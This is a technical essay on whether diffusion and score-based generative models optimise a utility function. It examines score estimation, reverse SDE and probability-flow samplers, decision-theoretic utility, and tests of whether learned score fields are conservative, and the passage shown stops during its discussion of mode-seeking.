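# Do diffusion and score-based generative models optimise a utility function?

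## How diffusion models generate, and what a utility function is

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns from examples, such as photographs, video clips or molecular structures, and then produces new items that resemble them. Generation starts from random noise. A neural network estimates how to make the noisy item slightly cleaner, the sampler takes a small step in that direction, and after many such steps (about a thousand in the early designs) the result is a finished image or molecule. These models are also called "score-based" because the network estimates a quantity called the score. At any noisy item, the score points towards more probable ones.

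The score in a diffusion model points towards higher probability, which suggests that the model has a goal. If the model is treated as a chooser, probability could be seen as its utility function. In decision theory, a utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the chooser prefers. Whether a diffusion model has one depends on what the sampler computes and on what the theory requires of a utility function.

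### From data to noise

The method has several historical versions, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, present them as one construction. It begins with a process that runs the wrong way, from data to noise:

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

Here $x$ is the item as a vector of numbers (one for every pixel value, say), and $t$ is the noise level, which runs from 0 for clean data to some large value $T$. The drift $f(x,t)$ is the systematic part of the change. The number $g(t)$ sets how much randomness enters, and $dw$ is a small increment of Brownian motion, a Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance $dt$ in every coordinate. An equation of this type is called a stochastic differential equation, or SDE.

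Designers usually choose a drift proportional to $x$, which either shrinks the item towards the origin or leaves its scale alone. One can then jump straight from a clean item $x_0$ to any noise level:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow from $f$ and $g$. Noise conditional score networks, which Song and Ermon introduced in 2019, set the drift to zero and simply keep adding noise. Denoising diffusion probabilistic models, the version that Ho and colleagues made popular in 2020, shrink the item as the noise comes in.

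The probability density of noisy items at level $t$ is $p_t$. At $t=0$ it is the data distribution, and at $t=T$ it is very nearly a Gaussian that does not depend on the data. The designers fix this noising process before any learning happens.

### The score, and how a network learns it

The score at noise level $t$ is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, a vector that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest and whose length is the rate of rise. Nobody has a formula for the density of photographs, so we can't get the score by differentiating one. Tweedie's formula lets us calculate the score from an estimate of the clean item behind a noisy one, which a network can learn to make from examples.

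The derivation is short. The noisy density is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each rescaled clean item:

$$p_t(x) = \int \mathcal{N}(x;\, \alpha_t x_0,\, \sigma_t^2 I)\, p_0(x_0)\, dx_0$$

Differentiating a bump with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(\alpha_t x_0 - x)/\sigma_t^2$. Dividing by $p_t(x)$ then turns the integral into an average over the clean items that could lie behind $x$, each weighted by its probability given $x$:

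$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \frac{\alpha_t\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] - x}{\sigma_t^2}$$

So the score is the average clean item given the noisy one, rescaled, minus the noisy item, all divided by the noise variance. A network that predicts clean data therefore also gives the score. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (Luo, 2022) adds a third equivalent target, the noise itself, since the score is minus the predicted noise divided by $\sigma_t$. Tweedie's formula returns the average of $x_0$ given $x$, though Luo writes it as if it returned $x_0$ itself. At high noise, that average is a blur of many possible images.

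The score at a fixed point can change direction as the noise falls. Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, −1 and +1, and the noising process does not rescale them ($\alpha_t = 1$). The average clean value given a noisy observation $x$ is then $\tanh(x/\sigma_t^2)$. At $x = 0.5$ with $\sigma_t = 1$, this average is 0.46, a value the data never take. The score is about −0.04, a weak pull towards zero, because at this noise level the two peaks in the density have merged into one at zero. When the noise falls to $\sigma_t = 0.5$, the average at the same point is 0.96 and the score is about +1.9, a strong pull towards +1.

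Training turns the formula into ordinary regression. The procedure takes a clean item, adds noise at a randomly chosen level, and compares the output of the network, $s_\phi(x_t,t)$, with the score of the one bump that the noisy item came from:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\omega(t)\, \left\| s_\phi(x_t,t) - \frac{\alpha_t x_0 - x_t}{\sigma_t^2} \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the network's weights, $\omega(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts, and the expectation runs over items, noise levels and noise draws. The target is easy to compute because it involves a single known $x_0$. Least-squares regression returns the average target given $x_t$, and by Tweedie's formula that average, taken over all the $x_0$ that could lie behind $x_t$, is the true score. Lai and colleagues credit this procedure, called denoising score matching, to Vincent, who showed in 2011 that its loss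 differs only by a constant from the squared distance to the true score, which nobody can compute.

### Energies and Langevin dynamics

Score-based models descend from an older class, the energy-based models, and the talk of hills and valleys comes from there. An energy-based model defines a density through a scalar function $E(x)$, the energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\, dx$$

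Low energy means high density. The normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is an integral over every possible item, and no computer can evaluate it for anything the size of an image.

Computing the score does not require the normalising constant $Z$. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$, and since $\log Z$ does not depend on $x$, its gradient is zero and $\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x)$. Conversely, integrating the score along a path from a reference point recovers $\log p$ up to a constant, provided that the vector field is the gradient of some scalar function. A trained network that outputs the vectors directly is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

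*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) specifies an energy-based model by its energy function, its inference procedure and its learning method. The inference procedure can either optimise the energy or sample from it. Optimisation looks for the point of lowest energy, while sampling visits every region in proportion to its probability, including high-energy regions. Since the same energy function can be used either way, its existence is weak evidence that anything optimises it.

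Langevin dynamics is the standard way to sample with nothing but the score:

$$dx = \nabla_x \log p(x)\, ds + \sqrt{2}\, dw$$

Here $s$ is running time, not noise level, and the density $p$ stays fixed. Without the noise term, this would be gradient ascent on the log-density, and each run would settle at a nearby peak. With noise of exactly this strength, points already distributed according to $p$ stay distributed that way, and under mild conditions points starting from any other distribution converge to $p$. Luo illustrates the difference with three runs on a mixture of Gaussians that start from the same point but end at different peaks. Without noise, all three would have followed the same path to the same peak.

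Langevin dynamics can take extremely long to move between peaks that lie far apart with little probability between them, and the problem worsens as the number of dimensions grows. Song and Ermon addressed this by running Langevin dynamics at a sequence of decreasing noise levels. The high noise levels merge the peaks so that runs can move about, and the lower levels then restore the detail.

### From noise to data

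Modern samplers make that descent continuous. Anderson proved in 1982 that a noising process of the kind above has an exact reversal, and that the reversal is itself an SDE:

$$dx = \left[ f(x,t) - g(t)^2\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x) \right] dt + g(t)\, d\bar{w}$$

This is the reverse SDE. The sampler draws a starting point from the Gaussian at $t=T$ and follows the equation down to $t=0$. The drift $f$ and the noise strength $g$ are the same as in the forward process, and $\bar{w}$ is Brownian motion in reversed time. Because $t$ decreases, $dt$ is negative, so the minus sign in front of the score moves the item in the direction of the score. The score is the only unknown, and the sampler uses the trained network in its place.

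Song and colleagues later gave a second route, the probability-flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation, with no randomness after the starting draw):

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

It has the same density $p_t$ as the reverse SDE at every noise level. The reason lies in the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes while its points drift and diffuse:

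$$\partial_t p_t = -\nabla \cdot (f p_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \Delta p_t = -\nabla \cdot \left[ \left( f - \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \nabla \log p_t \right) p_t \right]$$

The first term describes the flow due to the drift, and $\Delta p_t$, the sum of second derivatives, describes the spreading due to noise. The second equality holds because $p_t \nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$. Noise therefore changes the density exactly as a deterministic drift opposite to the score would. The ODE replaces the noise with this drift, which is where the factor of one half comes from.

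Lai and colleagues liken the reverse SDE to Langevin dynamics at a gradually falling temperature, which is a close but not exact comparison. The SDE applies the score at twice the strength the ODE does. Half of this score term, together with the fresh noise, forms a Langevin step that leaves $p_t$ unchanged, while the other half moves the density from one noise level to the next.

Two samplers can have the same density at every noise level and still follow different paths. In the example where the data are −1 and +1, some runs pass through 0.5 when $\sigma_t = 1$. Under the ODE, all of these runs end at +1, after a brief drift towards zero. Under the reverse SDE, about 73 per cent end at +1 and the rest at −1, which matches the true probabilities given a noisy observation of 0.5. Over all starting points, both samplers produce each value half of the time. Lai and colleagues stress that infinitely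 many processes share the same sequence of densities, so what is true of one sampler's paths may be false of another's, even if both produce the same outputs in the same proportions.

In practice, all these statements hold approximately, because the network estimates the score with some error, the sampler takes steps of finite size, and the starting Gaussian only approximates $p_T$.

### Training minimises a loss; sampling is a separate matter

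Training is optimisation, because it searches for the weights $\phi$ that minimise the loss $L(\phi)$. For denoising diffusion probabilistic models, the loss can also be read as a bound on the log-likelihood of the data, so lowering it raises the probability the model assigns to its training examples.

After training, the weights $\phi$ stay fixed and the sampler changes only $x$. It does not evaluate the loss, which would require a known clean original. The sampler can be chosen after training, since the same network can be used with both the SDE and the ODE. A least-squares model of house prices is also trained by minimising a loss, but this does not imply that its predictions are low or high, or that they maximise anything. Similarly, a well-trained diffusion model gives accurate scores, but whether following those scores maximises some quantity of the output is a separate question.

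### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A utility function represents a ranking of outcomes by giving each outcome a number, so that one outcome's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the chooser likes it at least as well. If a chooser ranks apples above pears and pears above plums, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 2 and −5. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. With finitely many outcomes, any ranking that compares every pair and contains no cycles has a utility function. For a continuum of outcomes, such as the space of all images, a further condition is needed. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that, roughly, a ranking without sudden jumps has a continuous utility function.

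An ordinal function is silent about risk. Is a pear for certain better than a coin toss between an apple and a plum? To answer, one needs preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that four conditions on such preferences are enough to yield a much stronger kind of utility. In plain words:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
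- Transitivity: a chooser who likes lottery A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, likes A at least as well as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the mixture containing A better than the one containing B.

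A chooser whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$ over outcomes, and conversely any chooser who maximises an expected value satisfies all four. The chooser's answers to questions about lotteries are enough to construct $u$. If the apple has utility 1 and the plum has utility 0, the pear's utility is the probability at which the chooser is indifferent between a pear for certain and a lottery that yields an apple with that probability and otherwise a plum. If that probability is 70 per cent, the pear has utility 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so $a u + b$, with $a$ positive, represents the same preferences as $u$. The theorem concerns only the pattern of preferences and does not require the chooser to compute $u$ or contain a representation of it.

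An energy with its sign reversed resembles a utility function. Both assign a scalar to each outcome, and adding a constant to either changes nothing. Dai and Du encourage the comparison by letting low energy stand for "plausible observations, compatible representations, or desirable outcomes", but plausible and desirable are different things. The two scalars also differ under rescaling, because doubling an energy squares the density, up to normalisation, and makes the sampler favour its most likely outputs far more heavily, while doubling a utility function leaves every preference unchanged.

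### Three claims inside one question

"Does the model optimise a utility function?" can be a question about outputs, runs or distributions. In each case, the utility function must distinguish some of these from others. Otherwise the claim is trivially true, since a constant function is at its maximum everywhere and the number of elapsed steps rises along any run.

The claim about outputs is that every finished output maximises a single function $U(x)$. A search that visits points in arbitrary order and returns the best one meets this claim, even though $U$ rises and falls along its path. Its outputs are all the same point, so their distribution does not maximise a quantity such as average $U$ plus entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

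The claim about runs is that some scalar, which may change with the noise level, rises along each run from noise to finished item. This is true of a walker who takes ten uphill steps from a random spot and then stops, even though the walker usually stops short of the summit. The spread of many such walkers reflects where they started, not the maximum of any such average.

A functional is a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution. The claim about distributions is that the distribution of outputs has the highest value of some functional among all the distributions allowed. For example, a fair die has the greatest entropy possible for six faces, though no single roll is better than another and the die does not move toward higher values of anything as it tumbles.

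The claim about outputs implies one version of the claim about distributions, because if every output maximises $U$, the distribution of outputs maximises the average of $U$. The reverse fails for functionals that reward spread, since a distribution can maximise one of these without every output maximising $U$, as the die shows. The average of a utility function does not reward spread, and it is the only form that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides.

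## Whether the learned field is the gradient of a scalar

A sampling run can be steepest ascent on a scalar only if the vector field it follows is the gradient of that scalar, and most vector fields are not the gradient of any scalar. The exact score is the gradient of $\log p_t$, but the sampler follows a network's estimate of it, and the error in that estimate need not be a gradient. If it is not, the estimated field is not the gradient of any scalar.

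### Two tests for a gradient

A vector field $v(x)$ is conservative if $v = \nabla U$ for some scalar function $U$. One test is whether the Jacobian of $v$, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial v_i/\partial x_j$, is symmetric. It must be symmetric if $v = \nabla U$, because $\partial v_i/\partial x_j$ and $\partial v_j/\partial x_i$ are then both the second derivative of $U$ with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$, and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

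The other test uses closed loops. Adding up the component of $\nabla U$ along a path gives the change in $U$ between its ends, so a path that returns to its start must give

$$\oint v \cdot dx = 0.$$

A hiker who walks in a circle gains no height overall, whatever the hills in between.

The loop-integral and Jacobian-symmetry tests agree for any smooth field defined on the whole space. The integral around a tiny square in the plane of $x_i$ and $x_j$ equals the square's area times $\partial v_j/\partial x_i - \partial v_i/\partial x_j$, which is zero when the Jacobian is symmetric. Tiny squares can fill any larger loop, and the contributions of their shared edges cancel, so the integral around the larger loop is also zero.

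The exact score passes, and Tweedie's formula gives a reason in terms of denoising. Differentiating the formula yields the Jacobian of the score:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\left( \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x] - I \right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x]$ is the covariance matrix of the clean items that could have produced $x$. It is symmetric because the covariance of two pixels doesn't depend on their order. With a perfect denoiser, brightening pixel 7 of the noisy image therefore changes the estimate of pixel 3 exactly as much as brightening pixel 3 changes the estimate of pixel 7.

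An ordinary network is not constrained to have a symmetric Jacobian. The simplest one, $v = Wx$, has Jacobian $W$, and nothing forces a matrix of learned weights to be symmetric. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, symmetry requires 306,936 separate equalities to hold at every point. *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models* (Horvat and Pfister, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Saremi that an unconstrained network can be exactly conservative only if the weights of its first hidden layer are parallel to those of its output layer, which ordinary training gives no reason to expect.

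When the noising drift is proportional to $x$, as it usually is, it is the gradient of a quadratic. The velocity in the probability-flow ODE is then conservative exactly when the network's estimate of the score is.

### A precedent in image restoration

Researchers in image restoration ran into this problem with a method called regularisation by denoising. The task is to recover an image $x$ from measurements $y = Ax + e$, where $A$ might be a blur and $e$ is noise. The classical approach minimises $\ell(x;y) + \lambda\rho(x)$. The loss $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the measurements, the regulariser $\rho$ penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Romano, Elad and Milanfar proposed to build the regulariser from any existing denoiser $f$:

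$$\rho(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top (x - f(x))$$

They gave its gradient as $x - f(x)$, which is what the denoiser removes. Algorithms built on that gradient worked very well at deblurring and at sharpening low-resolution images, and the formula seemed to show what objective the algorithms were minimising.

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, noticed that with many practical denoisers the algorithms did not minimise it. Differentiating $\rho$ correctly gives

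$$\nabla\rho(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2} f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[Jf(x)]^\top x,$$

where $Jf$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser. To get from here to $x - f(x)$ one needs local homogeneity, meaning that a slight rescaling of the input rescales the output by the same factor. This implies $[Jf(x)]\,x = f(x)$. One also needs a symmetric Jacobian, so that the transpose makes no difference.

Reehorst and Schniter proved that if the Jacobian of a denoiser $f$ is not symmetric, no function $\rho$ can serve as a regulariser with gradient $\nabla\rho(x) = x - f(x)$. If such a $\rho$ existed, then $f(x) = x - \nabla\rho(x)$ would be the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \rho(x)$. But the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to diffusion models, whose score estimates come from a denoiser by Tweedie's formula.

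They then measured the asymmetry of the Jacobian $J$ for six denoisers on 17 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using the ratio $\|J - J^\top\|^2/\|J\|^2$, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared matrix entries. The ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 4 for one whose entries all flip sign under transposition. A median filter scored 1.50. BM3D, a hand-designed method that filters similar patches together, scored 1.22, and non-local means, which averages similar patches, scored 0.25. The two trained networks scored much lower, with TNRD at 0.038 and DnCNN at 0.017. A wavelet method with a provably symmetric Jacobian scored zero to numerical precision.

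Reehorst and Schniter call all but the wavelet method far from symmetric, but that description suits the median filter better than DnCNN. The antisymmetric share of the Jacobian's squared size, which is a quarter of the ratio, is over a third for the median filter and about 0.4 per cent for DnCNN. DnCNN is also more similar to today's diffusion models, because it is a convolutional network. The original gradient formula failed for DnCNN mainly because it assumed homogeneity. Its relative squared error was 1.76, and dropping the assumption of symmetry reduced this only to 1.69. For the median filter, dropping the assumption of symmetry alone removed the whole error of 0.90.

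By the theorem, even a slight asymmetry in the Jacobian means that the learned field is not exactly the gradient of any scalar, though it may still be close to the gradient of one.

As a replacement, Reehorst and Schniter proposed to read the method as "score-matching by denoising". On this reading, $(f(x) - x)/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the noise variance the denoiser assumes, approximates the score of a slightly blurred density of images. The algorithms look for an image at which the pull towards likely images balances the pull towards the measurements:

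$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} A^\top (Ax - y) + \lambda\,(x - f(x)) = 0$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. For a perfect denoiser, the balance point is also a stationary point of an explicit objective, because the denoiser is derived from a log-density. For a practical denoiser, the balance point does not correspond to such an objective. Reehorst and Schniter still proved that one variant converges if the loss is convex, the denoiser never moves two images further apart, and a balance point exists. A procedure can therefore converge reliably without minimising an explicit cost. In one of their runs, on a noisy photograph of a starfish with a median filter as the denoiser, the algorithm approached a balance point, but the cost it was supposed to minimise did not fall.

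*Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (Tan, Mukherjee and Tang, 2025) still uses the older description of regularisation by denoising, introducing it as a way of constructing explicit regularisers.

### Measurements on diffusion models

Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, applied both tests to trained diffusion models. They used small models to keep the computation manageable. One generates MNIST handwritten digits with a network of about 4 megabytes and 1,000 noise levels. Another uses the same kind of network in a latent space, where a separate network compresses each digit into an 8-by-8 code.

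For the loop test they needed closed paths through the space of noisy images, and they built them in three ways:

- A random walk of 1,000 steps that has to end where it began. It can stray from the region where noisy images lie, and they included it to see how the network behaves there.
- A rotation of the noise. They paired up the coordinates of the noise vector and turned every pair through a full circle, which leaves the probability of the noise unchanged at every point on the way.
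- A chain of noisy versions of the same digit. They joined these by straight lines and then pushed the intermediate points out to the thin shell, of radius about $\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions, where nearly all Gaussian noise lies.

The loop integrals were not zero in either model. Vuong and colleagues compared them with the integrated magnitude of the linear term in the sampler's drift along the same path, and found the ratio significantly different from zero. For the derivative test, they computed blocks of 64 by 64 entries of the Jacobian at 256 noisy images per noise level, and the blocks were asymmetric. Each block covers at most 2,016 of the 306,936 pairs of pixels, but random selection should make it a fair sample. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for both pretrained models and models trained from scratch.

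So these networks do not output exact gradients, but it is harder to judge how far off they are. At high noise, the rotation path for a digit is about 176 units long ($2\pi\sqrt{784}$), and the score along it has length about 28. A loop integral of 5, for example, would correspond to an average component along the path of only 0.03. The rotating part of the field could be much larger than that if it mostly cancels between pairs of coordinates. Replacing a curve by finite steps also adds some error, which one could measure by running the same code on a mixture of Gaussians, whose score has a formula.

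Other groups describe the departure as small. Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured $\|J - J^\top\|^2$ for a network trained on 64-by-64 photographs of animal faces. They conclude that well-trained score networks are approximately conservative except near $t = 0$, where the exact score can change extremely fast from point to point. Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory*, report a curl that is "small but non-zero" in a two-dimensional physics problem. In two dimensions, a single number at each point captures all the asymmetry.

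Every group found a departure from zero, but they disagree about its size, and their measures are not comparable. The Jacobian of the score scales roughly as $1/\sigma_t^2$ in directions where the data hardly vary. A fixed percentage of asymmetry therefore makes $\|J - J^\top\|^2$ sixteen times larger each time the noise $\sigma_t$ halves. This change of scale may explain some of the rise that Thornton and colleagues found near $t = 0$. Dividing by $\|J\|^2$ makes almost any network look symmetric at high noise, where the Jacobian is close to $-I/\sigma_t^2$. The 4-megabyte network of Vuong and colleagues may also fit the score less well.

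Applying one measure to the same networks at several sizes and stages of training would settle the matter. The exact score is a gradient, so the asymmetry should shrink as the fit improves. If it levelled off instead, the architecture would be the more likely cause. A suitable measure would give the share of the field itself that is not the gradient of any scalar, and defining that share takes some care.

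### A rotating field that samples correctly

A field can fail both tests badly and still produce the right distribution. Take two dimensions and let $J$ now stand for a quarter turn, $J(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$. The score of the standard Gaussian is $-x$. Add a rotation of strength $\omega$:

$$v(x) = -x + \omega J x$$

On a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, the part $-x$ is perpendicular to the path and contributes nothing to the loop integral. The part $\omega J x$ points along the path with constant length $\omega r$, so the integral is $\omega r \times 2\pi r = 2\pi r^2\omega$. With $\omega = 3$ and $r = 1$, it is about 18.8. A scalar with this gradient would have to increase by about 18.8 over a lap that ends where it started, so no such scalar exists.

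Now run Langevin dynamics with $v$ in place of the score, $dx = v(x)\,ds + \sqrt{2}\,dw$. The rotation changes a density $p$ at the rate $-\nabla \cdot (p\,\omega J x)$. For the standard Gaussian, $\nabla p = -p\,x$, and therefore

$$\nabla \cdot (p\, J x) = p\,(\nabla \cdot Jx) - p\,(x \cdot Jx) = 0,$$

since a rotation neither compresses nor expands space, and $Jx$ is perpendicular to $x$. The standard Gaussian is exactly stationary for every $\omega$, and runs from any starting point converge to it. The points circulate round the origin for ever, but each region loses as much probability as it gains.

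The field also shows that a field can fail the tests and still increase a scalar along its paths. Without the noise, a point following $v$ spirals into the origin, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ increases all the way, though not by steepest ascent, because $v$ is not its gradient. If one removes $-x$ and keeps only the rotation, every path is a closed circle, and no continuous function can keep increasing along it. An asymmetric Jacobian therefore rules out steepest ascent on any scalar, but ruling out ascent altogether requires a stronger condition, such as paths that return to where they began.

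### When the extra part is harmless

Horvat and Pfister turned this kind of example into a general condition. Write the network's output as $\nabla \log p_t + r$, where $r$ is everything that differs from the true score. The ODE produces the correct density at every noise level exactly when

$$\nabla \cdot r + r \cdot \nabla \log p_t = 0,$$

which, after multiplication by $p_t$, becomes $\nabla \cdot (p_t\, r) = 0$. In other words, $r$ may stir the probability but may not pile it up anywhere. The same condition protects the reverse SDE, in which $r$ enters the density equation through the same term. Only the distribution is safe, however. A given starting point can end up at a different image.

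Being conservative is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct sampling. For example, a network that outputs zero everywhere is conservative, because zero is the gradient of a constant. But if the noising process has no drift, the ODE with that network leaves every point where it started, so the samples are pure noise.

Horvat and Pfister also prove that any reasonable field splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a harmless remainder, $v = \nabla\phi + r$ with $\nabla \cdot (p_t\, r) = 0$. The two parts are orthogonal in the sense that their dot product averages to zero over noisy items. Integration by parts gives the reason:

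$$\int (\nabla\phi \cdot r)\, p_t\, dx = -\int \phi\; \nabla \cdot (p_t\, r)\, dx = 0$$

The expected squared error of the network therefore splits into independent pieces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|v - \nabla \log p_t\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|\nabla\phi - \nabla \log p_t\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|r\|^2$$

Only the error in the gradient part of the learned field affects the distribution. Training also penalises the rotational part, so some of the training goes into removing a rotation that doesn't affect the distribution.

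The split depends on averaging under $p_t$, the density of noisy items, which is also the density used in training. Aarts and colleagues write a similar split with the ordinary condition $\nabla \cdot r = 0$. Under that condition, the cross term vanishes when integrated over all of space with equal weight, but in general it does not vanish when averaged under $p_t$.

The difference can change what the sampler produces. Suppose the target is a Gaussian with variances 4 and 1 along the two axes, and add the rotation $Jx$ to its score. The rotation satisfies $\nabla \cdot Jx = 0$, but it moves points in circles, while the contours of the density are ellipses. The stationary distribution of the Langevin dynamics then has variances of 2.08 and 1.48 and a covariance of 0.48, rather than the target's 4, 1 and 0. The field $(-4x_2,\; x_1)$, which follows Horvat and Pfister's counter-example, moves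 points along the ellipses and leaves the distribution unchanged.

Vuong and colleagues also arrive at the condition $\nabla \cdot r + r \cdot \nabla \log p_t = 0$, and use it to explain why their non-conservative models still generate good digits. In the latent model, they report that the left-hand side is near zero on average over 256 noisy samples, though not for each sample. The average is uninformative, because under $p_t$ it equals $\int \nabla \cdot (p_t\, r)\, dx$, which is zero for almost any $r$ that does not grow too fast. For example, if $p_t$ is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the network outputs $-2x$, twice the true score, the left-hand side is $x^2 - 1$. This averages to zero, but the error would ruin the samples. The error leaves the distribution unchanged if the expression is zero at every point, and their data do not show that it is. Their broader proposal, to treat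 training as fitting the velocity of a gradient flow on distributions, does not depend on this check.

A rotating remainder can matter for other uses of the network. Horvat and Pfister estimated a dataset's dimension from how small displacements grow or shrink along the sampling path. For a two-dimensional Gaussian placed in five dimensions, a conservative network gave the right answer, because two directions kept their spread near the end of sampling and the other three collapsed. With an unconstrained network, all five directions kept some spread. In further tests on curved surfaces, neither a larger network nor a penalty on asymmetry fixed the problem.

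### Networks that output an energy

The learned field is guaranteed to be the gradient of a scalar if the network outputs an energy $E_\theta(x,t)$ instead of a vector and the sampler uses $-\nabla_x E_\theta$ as the score. Salimans and Ho tried this for images in 2021. According to Horvat and Pfister, they found image quality similar to that of an unconstrained network, but the method needed more computation because each score requires an extra backward pass. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether enforcing conservativity helps. Many practitioners took this as justification for leaving the constraint out.

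The added computation is greater in training, because the loss already contains a gradient of the energy with respect to $x$, and the optimiser must differentiate this again with respect to the weights. Thornton and colleagues found such training unstable. They attribute this to the high variance of the denoising loss and to the differentiation step, which lacks the normalisation and shortcut connections that keep modern networks stable. Aarts and colleagues also report that training takes more computation and requires smooth activation functions.

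Thornton and colleagues' solution is distillation. They first train an ordinary score network $s_{\text{teach}}$, then fit the energy to it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|\nabla_x E_\theta(x,t) + s_{\text{teach}}(x,t)\|^2.$$

The target is now the teacher's smooth estimate instead of a single clean image, which makes the loss much less noisy. They also write the energy in terms of a network with the teacher's architecture, so they can start from the teacher's weights. The table gives their Fréchet inception distances for unconditional generation, which compare the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

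| Dataset | Ordinary score network | Energy trained directly | Energy distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.21 | 6.17 | 3.01 |
| CelebA, 64×64 | 1.89 | 2.87 | 2.60 |
| AFHQv2, 64×64 | 2.35 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| FFHQ, 64×64 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.64 |

Distillation closes most of the gap on CIFAR-10 but leaves a substantial one on the animal faces of AFHQv2. The gap on the human faces of FFHQ was very small to begin with. The remaining differences probably come from imperfect fitting of the energy rather than from the loss of useful rotation in the teacher, because Horvat and Pfister's result shows that removing a harmless remainder does not change the distribution. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Thornton and colleagues tested the method on medium-sized image datasets and had not yet tried larger ones or other kinds of data.

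Distillation also provides the missing measure of how far a network is from conservative. With a flexible enough energy network, the lowest possible distillation loss is $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|r\|^2$, the mean squared size of the part of the teacher's field that no scalar's gradient can match. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\|s_{\text{teach}}\|^2$ gives a share between 0 and 1 that one could compare across networks and noise levels. In practice the energy network fits imperfectly, so the measured share would be an upper bound on the true one.

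### What a scalar adds

If the learned field is the gradient of a scalar energy, the model ranks all items consistently at a fixed noise level, because the difference in energy between two items is the same whichever path one takes between them. With a rotating field, the apparent difference depends on the path. Economists impose an analogous symmetry condition before they attribute a consumer's demands to a utility function. Aarts and colleagues use the learned energy as the weight in an ordinary Metropolis simulation, which accepts or rejects each proposed move according to the difference in energy, a quantity that a vector field alone would not have defined.

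But a scalar does not by itself make the sampler climb the log-density. In the version of the noising process that shrinks items as noise comes in, the drift is $-\tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2 x$ and the final distribution is a standard Gaussian $\pi$. As the noise level falls, the ODE moves each point with velocity

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2 \left( x + \nabla_x \log p_t(x) \right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2\, \nabla_x \log \frac{p_t(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

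At each instant, then, the probability flow ODE performs steepest ascent on the ratio of the density to that of pure noise, and this ratio changes as $t$ falls. If the data follow a standard Gaussian, the score at every noise level is $-x$, which is exactly a gradient and points straight at the peak of the density. But the ratio is constant, so the ODE doesn't move any points. The reverse SDE does move them, but their average squared distance from the peak stays the same.

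A built-in energy also does not change what the sampler computes. On CIFAR-10, Thornton and colleagues sampled from both the ordinary network and the distilled energy with 35 network evaluations per image. The sampler needed only the gradient of the energy, not its value. If following the ordinary network's field does not count as optimisation, neither does following nearly the same field from an energy network.

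## Whether sampling seeks the most probable output

Sampling is often described as following the score uphill to a mode, a point of highest density. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) mentions a version of this description in its introduction, in which the sampler maximises the likelihood of the item under the noisy data distribution. Testing the description means asking whether a run climbs the log-density and ends at a mode when the network supplies the exact score, so that errors in the learned field play no part.

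If data scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a correct sampler has to reproduce the scatter, and about a third of its outputs lie more than 0.2 from the nearer peak. If values near +1 are nine times as common as values near −1, a tenth of the runs still have to end near the lower peak. The earlier example, with data only at −1 and +1, seems to support the description because all its data are at peaks, so every run ends at one.

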